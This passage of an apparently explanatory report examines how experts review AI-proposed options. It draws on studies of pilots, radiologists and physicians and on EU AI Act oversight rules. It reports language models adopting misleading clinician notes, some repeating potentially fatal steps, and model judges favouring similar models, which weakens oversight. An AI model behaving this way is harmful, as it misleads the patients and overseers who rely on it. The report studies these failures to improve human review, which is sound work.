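| Feedback | The expert has seen prompt results in many similar cases | The expert has seen few similar cases or rarely learned the result |
| Local facts | The prompt leaves out facts that could rule the option out | The prompt contains those facts, or the model has information the expert lacks |
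| Reversibility | A mistake would be hard to undo | The reviewer can undo the action quickly |
| Reason for the omission | The expert can name a flaw that still applies | The expert never considered it, or conditions have changed |
| Past accuracy | The expert has done better on this type of problem | The model has done better on this type of problem |

The evidence is strongest for past accuracy, which made a large difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. The evidence for feedback is suggestive. The case for easy checking and reversibility rests mainly on the arithmetic above, though the mathematical example shows what a good check can achieve.

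Missing local facts are harder to judge, because the reviewer may not realise that the model lacks them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends working out which partner has relevant information that the other lacks. The engineer should therefore ask whether the model was given the job schedule, and whether its output draws on something in the log that the engineer skipped.

Some of these features can favor an option while others count against it. Restoring last night's backup over the live database would be hard to undo, but restoring it onto a spare machine is a safe way to test the backup. Repairing the storage volume would close the shop, but reading the disk's error counters takes a minute and changes nothing. The engineer can stop the reporting job and read the counters while waiting to see whether orders start moving again.

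## How seeing a model's options changes what reviewers think of

We calculated the combined coverage of 0.88 earlier by assuming that the engineer and the model each drew up a list alone. In practice, the engineer usually reads the model's six repairs first, and reading them may change which other repairs the engineer thinks of.

Reviewers who see a model's answer may anchor on it, which means staying too close to the first answer they see. If a model estimates that a repair will take four hours, an engineer who would have guessed one hour may settle on three. A displayed option can also hold a person's attention so that others don't come to mind, as the familiar win did for the chess masters. The engineer may also search less because the model's six repairs look like enough.

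The list can also change how the engineer reads the situation. A language model that introduces its repairs by writing that the errors suggest a failing disk has also supplied a diagnosis. In the RPD model, the action that comes to mind depends on the kind of situation a person recognises. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, describes a related problem called reasoning backward, in which the pilot starts from a recommended decision instead of working forward from the surroundings.

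The damage depends on how much the engineer's own search suffers. Suppose the model's list contains the best repair 60% of the time, and let *s* be the probability that the engineer thinks of the best repair when the list lacks it. The combined coverage is

*0.6 + 0.4 × s*

If the list has no effect on the engineer's thinking, *s* is 0.7 and the coverage is 0.88. If *s* falls to 0.25, the coverage is 0.7, the same as for the engineer's own list. If the engineer stops thinking of alternatives, the coverage is the model's 0.6. The engineer can therefore search much less and still do as well as they would alone, as long as nothing else gets worse. But if choosing from the longer list also lowers selection accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85, *s* has to be at least 0.46 for this to hold.

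Agreement also becomes less informative. In the earlier example with independent errors, the expert and the model agreed on 59 problems out of 100 and were right on 95% of those. If the expert instead adopts the model's answer on 30 typical problems and judges the other 70 alone, they agree on about 71 problems but are right on only 84% of those. A manager who looked only at the approval records would see more agreement and might take it as a good sign.

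### Pilots and suggested routes

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested what happens when a computer suggests a plan to experienced people. They recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to reroute an aircraft around bad weather in four cases, using one of three versions of a planning program.

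In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes point by point, and the program calculated the time and fuel. In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had the same tools but displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. Ten pilots used each version.

| Case | The computer's route | Sketching pilots who chose it | On-request pilots | Automatic pilots |
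|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable, but close to a storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North of a storm, with helpful winds | 6 of 10 (any northern route) | 9 of 10 (any northern route) | 10 of 10 (any northern route) |
| 3 | Poor, between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North of a storm, slightly faster | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first case, pilots who could get a suggestion searched less. Six of the sketching pilots worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups. Six of them also chose a route that stayed further from the storm.

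Layton and colleagues traced this to the work of drawing the route. To continue it past the storm, a sketching pilot had to zoom in on the point where the aircraft could turn south. The close-up showed how near the turn was to the storm, which led pilots to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the suggested route on a map of the whole country, saw that it was clear of the weather and accepted it.

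The researchers hadn't predicted this difference. They wrote that they too had failed to consider the uncertainty adequately when they designed the case.

The third case was the important test because the computer's route was poor. The program treated forecasts as certain, so if a pilot allowed no turbulence or rain, it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two large thunderstorms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and the gap could have closed. A western route was clearly better, and the program would propose it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain. The automatic version displayed the eastern route.

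Less search doesn't explain why four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the suggested route. Nine of the ten worked out fundamentally different routes in detail, compared with five pilots in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. Several drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence forecast near its end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the suggested route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One chose the suggested route and then said the western one was better.

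The pilots had therefore thought of the better route but rejected it during screening because of a single flaw. They did not look as hard for flaws in the computer's route.

Layton and colleagues' claim that the design induced 40% of the pilots to select a poor plan is too strong, because one of the ten sketching pilots chose the same route without any suggestion. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap of four to one or wider in that direction about 15% of the time. All the pilots also saw the cases in the same order, so pilots in the automatic group had already seen two sound suggestions, which may have made them trust the third. The evidence from the first case is much stronger (nine pilots against two), but the computer's route in that case was acceptable.

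A follow-up, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith and colleagues, 1997), supports the general conclusion. It reports on the same three designs with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground, and 30 pilots, apparently the ones from the earlier study. An early suggestion affected how people assessed the situation and evaluated the alternatives, and a poor one could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

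### Radiologists who answered first

None of the pilots recorded a plan before seeing the automatic suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested whether recording a judgement first makes a difference. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years' experience, looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. The AI, an image classifier rather than a language model, gave its confidence in every finding and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%.

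Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers, then saw the output and could revise them. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second.

That gap looks trivial, but most of the findings were absent from any one X-ray, so nearly everybody agreed on them. The effect is easier to see around the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence hardly changes but the triangle appears:

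| AI confidence in the finding | Marked present by radiologists who saw the output with the X-ray | Marked present by radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

The radiologists who answered first rarely revised their answers, so their rise of 15 percentage points must come mostly from the X-rays. The other group's rise was 28 points, so the extra 13 points are a rough measure of the triangle's influence.

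The influence made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on findings where radiologists usually agree, because the correct answers were most reliable there. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output with the X-ray were 96% accurate, and those who answered before seeing it were 94% accurate. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%.

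Across all findings, these effects almost cancelled out, leaving accuracy at 91% and 90%. Both figures are lower than the 93% that someone would have scored by marking every finding absent, and the AI alone scored 94%.

The order made little difference to how radiologists judged findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists marked it present 67% of the time if they saw the output with the X-ray and 65% if they answered first. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined the X-ray harder when a mistake could be dangerous. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, and with only 19 participants, the result needs to be replicated.

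### Physicians and a language model

In the diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 physicians could use a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case, and 43 wrote their own answers before consulting it (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025 preprint). Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored slightly higher overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .22). They scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the parts of the test covering the final diagnosis and next steps (p = .026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than a planned main result. Still, the trial does not support the idea that physicians always do better if they commit to their own answer first.

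The model's high accuracy limits what this trial can show about anchoring. The model scored 87% or 90% alone (the preprint gives both figures), so moving towards its answer was usually a good idea. Unlike the flight-planning experiment, this trial had no case in which the computer was set up to be wrong.

The two procedures differed in more than their order, because physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but the overlap described earlier suggests that the physicians' answers influenced its list. This may partly explain why answering first brought no advantage.

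Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this reverse effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. In one analysis of data from the trial, GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 79.4% of simulations when the model had seen the clinician's list, and in 8.3% when it had not.

The main experiment used 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it more often on the second attempt, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that gain must come from models copying the diagnosis from the clinician's list.

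When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro with a high reasoning setting showed no drop. The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

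Newer models that reason before answering therefore seem less easily influenced, though in some model families extra reasoning made no consistent difference. The clinicians' notes in the main experiment were simulated, and the researchers deliberately wrote some of them to mislead, so ordinary mistakes may have a smaller effect.

An engineer who types that the reporting job is probably to blame, and then asks what to do, has partly determined the answer.

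### Variety across reviewers

When several people see the same suggestion, their answers tend to become more alike. In the first flight-planning case, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion chose the same route. The sketching pilots' routes varied more, and in the third case they varied much more.

The loss of variety had advantages. In the second case, four sketching pilots flew south of the storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketching pilot went round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route. The suggestions prevented many inefficient plans, but in the first case they also eliminated most of the cautious ones.

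Fogliato and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. They measured agreement between radiologists with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.55 among radiologists who saw the AI's output with the X-ray and 0.49 among those who answered before seeing the output. A second reviewer who has read the same list as the first therefore adds less than a second opinion normally would.

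Neither experiment tested people again after taking the aid away, so neither can show whether pilots who had used suggestions would later consider fewer routes of their own, or whether they would have learned something from the computer's better ones. The tasks were also fairly narrow. A pilot going round a storm has two main directions to consider, while someone thinking of ways to prevent the next database failure has far more room for original ideas, so suggestions could reduce variety more there.

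### Suggestions that help and first answers that stick

A suggestion can also help someone think beyond their own first idea. In the third case, the pilots who saw an automatic suggestion explored more kinds of route than the others, perhaps because they could compare it with their own plan. In the second case, the suggested route led pilots away from the gap that looked easier on the weather map. The model's list could similarly help an engineer who thinks of the reporting job every time orders stall to consider other possibilities.

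Answering first also has a drawback if people then defend their answer. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of the judgements that had differed from the AI's. Each finding was either present or absent, so whenever a radiologist and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The accuracy figures imply that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of these cases, so the radiologists should have changed their minds far more often.

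They also seemed less troubled by disagreement. When they found something critical that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for radiologists who saw the output with the X-ray. Fogliato and colleagues suggested that reopening a finished judgement takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption. The radiologists may simply have trusted themselves more than a tool some of them considered inaccurate.

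Experts can underuse a system's output even when they haven't already committed to an answer. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The research team thought this was because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure.

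Physicians in the trial with GPT-4 revised their first answers more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Of the physicians who answered first, 14 only pasted in the required text and never discussed the case with the model, yet all 14 changed something after reading its analysis. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Everett and colleagues required physicians to keep or revise each answer, and the model explained in writing where its assessment differed from theirs. The veterinary radiologists saw only percentages and triangles. Written reasons may make it easier to reconsider an answer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

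### Experts and novices

These experiments provide good evidence that what a computer displays influences even experts, since experienced pilots, dispatchers and radiologists all responded to it. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and how much they had flown, and Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to physicians' scores. Neither study was large enough to rule out a modest benefit from experience.

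It is less clear whether novices are affected more. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier experiments with lay participants that tested whether answering first helps. One found that people relied less on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in performance, and the third found no anchoring and no difference in performance. These results are about as mixed as those for experts.

Experts have more to lose than novices from seeing the model's list first. A novice with no workable repair in mind loses little by starting from the list. The engineer already has the reporting job in mind, which isn't on the list, and may never mention it after seeing the list. For an unfamiliar fault, such as the one with the disk, the engineer is more like a novice, and seeing the list early is more likely to help.

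## Designing review by people and by models

If the engineer writes "stop the reporting job" on a notepad before opening the model's list, they will still have the idea after reading the six repairs. Of several possible changes to how people review a model's proposals, this one takes the least effort. Most tests of such changes have asked lay people to choose between a few fixed answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about experts reviewing open-ended proposals.

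### Writing down one's own option first

The note preserves an option that the model may have missed. It also keeps disagreement informative, because the engineer can compare two independently produced sets of options.

Designers of decision aids call measures like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before using a system's answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, describe four versions, in which people answer first and then revise, wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, see it only on request, or see the system's explanation without its answer. Earlier experiments found that such measures reduced over-reliance but could also take more time and lower people's trust in the system. *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to the AI when that is inappropriate.

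Reducing over-reliance on AI doesn't always improve decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which some people saw recommendations only on request or after a wait. They relied less on wrong advice than people who saw recommendations and explanations immediately, but performed no better.

Answering before seeing the model's answer seems to take only modestly longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the model's answer first. That difference could be due to chance. It grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians, all in the group that answered first, who hadn't always followed the instructions, for example by not giving the model their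 own answers. People under more pressure than these volunteers would probably skip steps more often.

The engineer should also hide the note from the model at first, because a model's list tends to move towards what the user has suggested. Lopez and colleagues found this for recommended next steps as well as for diagnoses. At least three of a model's next steps matched the clinician's in 20.3% of simulations when the model worked alone and in 53.8% after it read an expert's reasoning. The engineer can give the model facts, such as the logs and the job schedule, and leave out their theory. If they have already typed the theory, adding that they are unsure may help. In three recent models, signals of the clinician's uncertainty recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of good ones.

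Writing an option down first helps least when the reviewer has no idea what to do. A forced guess adds little to the options and gives the reviewer something to defend, so reviewers should be allowed to write "no idea yet" instead.

### One proposal, a few or a long list

A single proposal is quick to review and suits routine actions that are easy to undo. However, a model may generate the right answer without ranking it first. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 with a higher reasoning setting included the correct diagnosis on its list about 82% of the time but ranked it first only about 58% of the time. A reviewer who saw only the top answer would have missed a correct diagnosis lower on the list in roughly a quarter of cases.

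Hiding a model's predictions when they are likely to be wrong can also lead reviewers to make mistakes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians judged three patient cases alone and six with an AI. For some clinicians, the system hid its inaccurate predictions and displayed a message saying that it deferred to them. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, but increased false negatives. Perhaps some clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find.

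Showing a few proposals can be a reasonable middle course. Kornowicz cites an image-classification experiment by Cresswell and colleagues (2024) in which people made more accurate decisions when they saw a set of the most likely answers. The researchers used conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes the set larger when the system is less certain. The method needs past cases with known answers, which a company may not have for rare database failures.

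Longer lists contain more variety, but they take longer to read and their options are worse on average. To broaden physicians' thinking, Everett and colleagues had their model give five diagnoses and seven next steps, although the physicians' answer forms asked for three of each. Nobody in the trial saw a shorter list, so the trial can't show whether the extra options helped.

Three or four different kinds of action would be a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar problem, with the rest available on request. The six database repairs fall into four kinds, because three of them are ways of running the database somewhere else. But grouping can hide important differences. Restoring last night's backup would lose today's orders, while switching to an up-to-date standby copy would keep them.

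### Asking for evidence for and against

Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system helps a person rule out unlikely options or think of new ones, then provides evidence for and against whichever option they want to examine. It need not recommend anything. This should help an engineer test the reporting-job theory without replacing it with the explanation the model ranks highest.

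Le and colleagues built a version using the weight of evidence, a measure of how strongly a fact *x* supports a hypothesis *h*:

*weight = log (probability of x if h is true / probability of x if h is false)*

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose storage errors appear in 60% of incidents caused by a failing disk and 10% of other incidents. The errors have a weight of log 6, or about 1.8. If the disk's error counters are steady in 20% of failing-disk incidents and 90% of others, steady counters have a weight of about −1.5. The two facts nearly cancel, provided they are independent once the cause is known.

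The total leaves out how common failing disks are. If they cause one incident in 20, storage errors with steady counters raise the probability of a failing disk only from 5% to about 7%. An engineer who saw only a balanced display of evidence might guess 50%.

In the main experiment, 302 lay participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The AI chose the wrong price category for half of the houses. One group saw the AI's recommendation with the supporting evidence, another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw evidence for and against all three categories.

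| Measure | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, for the AI's answer | Evidence for all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. The third group did best on it and took no longer than the others.

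The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. When people saw evidence for every answer instead of a recommendation, they were about 21 percentage points less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but about 7 points more likely to disagree when it was right. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, recommendations would lead to more right answers than evidence would once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because some people who rejected a wrong price would have picked another wrong one.

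Misleading evidence also remained a problem. The evidence for one house clearly pointed to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Miller worked on that study. Kornowicz's test, which did not involve Miller, found no benefit. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those who could open evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score (0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without any AI), though the differences between groups could be due to chance. They took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round, despite a bonus for accuracy. The AI was only slightly better than unaided participants, so it could offer little help.

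These results fit a warning in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Neither experiment tested experts or arguments about open-ended options. A language model can also argue fluently for and against almost any repair, so the engineer should ask for the log line behind each point. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering study that gives this some support. In that study, by Kim and colleagues (2025), listing sources in answers was associated with less over-reliance. The engineer should ask about a repair only after the model has produced its own list, because the question reveals the engineer's theory.

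### Asking what would make a proposal fail

Mental simulation can reveal a flaw only if the reviewer can imagine it. Asking the model how a proposal might fail could raise possibilities the reviewer would not have thought of. Klein recommends a similar exercise for teams, the premortem, in which people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why.

The evidence that this helps reviewers is weak. Both tests of evaluative AI included evidence against each answer, but neither measured the effect of that evidence separately from the effect of the supporting evidence. In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, a model chose less aggressive actions after writing about the risk of a hostile reaction. This shows that such a question can change a model's choices, but not that it improves them.

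The way a reviewer phrases a question probably affects the model's answer. When Lopez and colleagues had simulated clinicians argue with models, some models changed position easily and others hardly at all. Even otherwise resilient models had trouble with misleading arguments. A leading question such as "Won't this lose orders?" may therefore get the model to agree without checking. It is safer to ask what conditions would make a repair fail and what the engineer would see under those conditions. For example, the model might answer that switching to the standby copy won't help if both copies are on the same damaged storage.

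Every action can fail somehow, so a reviewer who asks "How could this fail?" only about the model's options will be biased towards their own. They should ask the same question about the reporting job and about doing nothing. The answers are least useful when the danger depends on something the model doesn't know.

### A procedure for an unfamiliar option

The following steps are based on the evidence on recognition, screening and review, but they are a proposal and haven't been tested as a protocol. They apply when the reviewer doesn't recognise an option but can't immediately fault it. In this example, that option is the sixth repair, which is to stop accepting orders and repair the storage volume. The engineer has already written down "stop the reporting job".

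1. Which cues does the option rely on? The engineer asks the model to point to them and say what else should be true if it is right. It points to the storage errors and writes that a failing disk should also have rising error counters and slow down other tables. The engineer now has expectations to check, as a fire commander would.

2. Which local constraint might it break? The engineer lists the facts that would rule the repair out tonight, such as a sale that ends at midnight or an out-of-date backup. The model may have no way of knowing these.

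3. Can someone simulate it or try it reversibly? Closing the shop would be expensive, but the engineer can safely read the error counters and pause the reporting job first. Before pausing it, they write down that orders should start moving within five minutes if the job is to blame.

4. Who else could judge it? A storage specialist or the hosting company's support team may have seen many failing disks. The engineer sends them the log and the counters without a conclusion, so that their judgement is independent.

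For the second step, Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025) offer a way to record an expert's unwritten constraints in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*. They point out that searching documents can't give a model knowledge that nobody has written down. Their method is to ask the expert about combinations of conditions, skipping those whose answers follow from earlier ones. Suppose three conditions would make closing the shop safer: a current backup, no sale in progress and a specialist on call. If the engineer would approve the repair with only the specialist on call, they would presumably also approve it if either or both of the other conditions were also met, so one answer settles four of the eight combinations. This works only if improving one condition never makes the decision worse, and the questioning should be done before an emergency.

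The third step can be very informative. With the invented figures used earlier, storage errors alone put the probability of a failing disk at 24%. Steady counters lower it to 7%, and rising ones raise it to 72%. The engineer can then combine the counters with what happens to the orders:

| | Orders start moving | Orders stay stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Counters steady | Reject the repair tonight and investigate the storage errors tomorrow | Look for a third explanation |
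| Counters rising | Keep the shop open for now and plan an urgent repair | Approve the repair unless a local constraint rules it out |

The procedure fails if the engineer never treats the option as unfamiliar, perhaps because it resembles a repair that went wrong last year. It can also take too long, so the engineer should stop once further delay would do more harm than a better choice could prevent. Even a test that looks safe may not be. For example, copying all the data from a failing disk strains it further.

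### Experts, novices and written accounts of expertise

An experienced engineer can reject a bad repair in seconds because they know what has failed before, but they may also reject a good one because they don't recognise it. A new engineer may be more open to the storage repair but have no basis for rejecting the backup that would lose today's orders. People who do a task better also seem to judge better when to trust an AI, so the experienced engineer should usually make the final decision. The new engineer is most useful for asking why an option has been ruled out.

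Written guidance might give novices some of the expert's basis for judgement, but experts often can't explain what they know. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could explain it for them. They gave GPT-4o a set of 320 extracts from online maths lessons. Each extract ended with a pupil's mistake and came with two replies, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model described, in eight steps, how the experts decided what to write.

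The researchers then showed different guidance to 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths and had them reply to pupils' mistakes. The experts' own account was a three-step framework based on earlier interviews with four tutors. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring:

| Guidance | Experts' average lead over novices |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 |
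| Model's account, written without examples | 0.48 |
| Model's account from examples, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| Model's account from examples, with no limit | −0.09 |

The last account closed the gap and did significantly better than the experts' own. But about four-fifths of that advantage came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance. One of its steps was for tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of replies in that group opened with something like "Good try". Acknowledging effort is easy to teach and may be worthwhile, but it is a small part of expertise.

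Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). The study did not measure whether pupils learned more. The method also depended on a capable model. In a related test where models wrote the replies, an account from the older Claude 3 Haiku did not improve them.

Such accounts might also help reviewers, but the participants only wrote replies and did not judge anyone else's. A reviewer mainly needs to know what to reject and why, and a record of what experts did contains few of the options they ruled out. A company could instead give a model its past proposals, including the rejected ones, with the reasons for each decision and the outcomes. The resulting account might warn a new engineer that backups are made only at night. It would probably also repeat the experts' mistaken rejections,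 so somebody should check it against outcomes. A fair test would have novices review proposals with known flaws, with and without the account.

### Models as reviewers

A second model can review far more proposals than a person can, but it may prefer options that resemble its own. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) present evidence consistent with this concern in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* They collected 307 moral dilemmas, about half adapted from film plots and half about situations an AI system might face. Each dilemma began with two options, and the researchers added a compromise and a reframed alternative. A compromise keeps something important from each side, while a reframed alternative changes the problem, for instance by considering somebody the original options ignored. If the choice were between closing the online shop and keeping it open, a compromise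 might be to accept orders but confirm them later.

People wrote the added alternatives for 164 dilemmas and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five human participants judged each dilemma, and the majority decided. The 15 models saw the options in shuffled order and answered five versions of the prompt. The table gives how often each group chose either a compromise or a reframed alternative:

| Who chose | Alternatives written by people | Alternatives written by GPT-5 |
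|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| Open models | 34.5% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models chose the added alternatives twice as often when GPT-5 had written them, while authorship made almost no difference to people's choices. The gap was nearly as large for the other models as for GPT-5, so it is not just a matter of GPT-5 preferring its own work.

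Choi and colleagues call the gap descriptive rather than causal because people and GPT-5 wrote alternatives for different dilemmas. GPT-5's dilemmas may have been easier to resolve by compromise. If so, people would probably have chosen more of GPT-5's alternatives too, unless the difference between the two sets of dilemmas mattered only to models.

Quality is another possible explanation. In a separate comparison on the same dilemmas, evaluators preferred GPT-5's compromises to those from other sources 58% of the time, and people's compromises 29% of the time. The models may therefore have recognised better alternatives, although the human participants didn't choose them more often. GPT-5's reframed alternatives did best overall, but evaluators considered Claude Sonnet 4.5's more feasible. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have people and models write alternatives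 for the same dilemmas, then rewrite them all in the same style before anyone chose.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* examines a related problem, whether models are lenient towards models that make similar mistakes. It measures similarity as

*(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

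Nine models judged other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained for each judge. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The study did not vary similarity experimentally, so the link may not be causal.

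Asking one model many times can remove erratic errors, but not shared ones. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times after it had read misleading clinical notes, then kept only the harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. The average rate at which models repeated potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter would discard a good repair that a model suggests only occasionally, so it suits a final safety check better than a search for ideas.

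A model reviewer is most useful when it adds evidence that the first model didn't have. It could test a repair on a copy of the database or check it against a list of local constraints. If the reviewer must choose between the engineer's repair and the first model's, someone should first remove the authors' names and rewrite both repairs in the same format. That precaution is untested and might not remove every sign of who wrote each repair.

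### Approving many proposals

Careful review is slow. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent about 11 minutes on each case, which allows five or six an hour. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial, in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. A software agent can easily request permission more than six times an hour, and the reviewer can then do little but skim.

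People skip checks even when they have few decisions to make. In Kornowicz's experiment, each participant had only four estimates to make, but more than a third of those who could open the evidence didn't do so every time. Reliable systems may make this worse, because people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day and four of them are harmful. A reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but misses all four, and neither their accuracy nor their approval rate reveals the problem. Reviewing each request for one minute takes 200 minutes. If 180 of the requests are easy to undo, the company could approve those automatically and keep a record. The reviewer could then spend the same 200 minutes on the other 20, which allows ten minutes each, about as long as the physicians took per case.

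This fails if the agent mislabels a request as reversible, or if many small changes add up to one that nobody can undo, so the reviewer should still check a random sample of the automatic approvals. The company can also measure how well reviewers catch problems by planting requests with known flaws in a safe test system. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%.

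### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will also require human oversight of high-risk systems, such as many of those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. An assistant that repairs an online shop's database would probably not count as high-risk.

The law firm DLA Piper says that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

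*Article 14* requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

These requirements do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Article 14 of the Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include the uses mentioned above. DLA Piper gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, such as safety components.

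Article 14 leaves most design choices open, including whether reviewers should record their own option first and how many alternatives they should see. A company could make its staff aware of automation bias and still give them a single proposal and a few seconds to approve it, though it would struggle to argue that the oversight was effective. DLA Piper recommends recording and analysing cases in which people override a system. If the company also records what happened afterwards, it can find out which rejections were mistakes.
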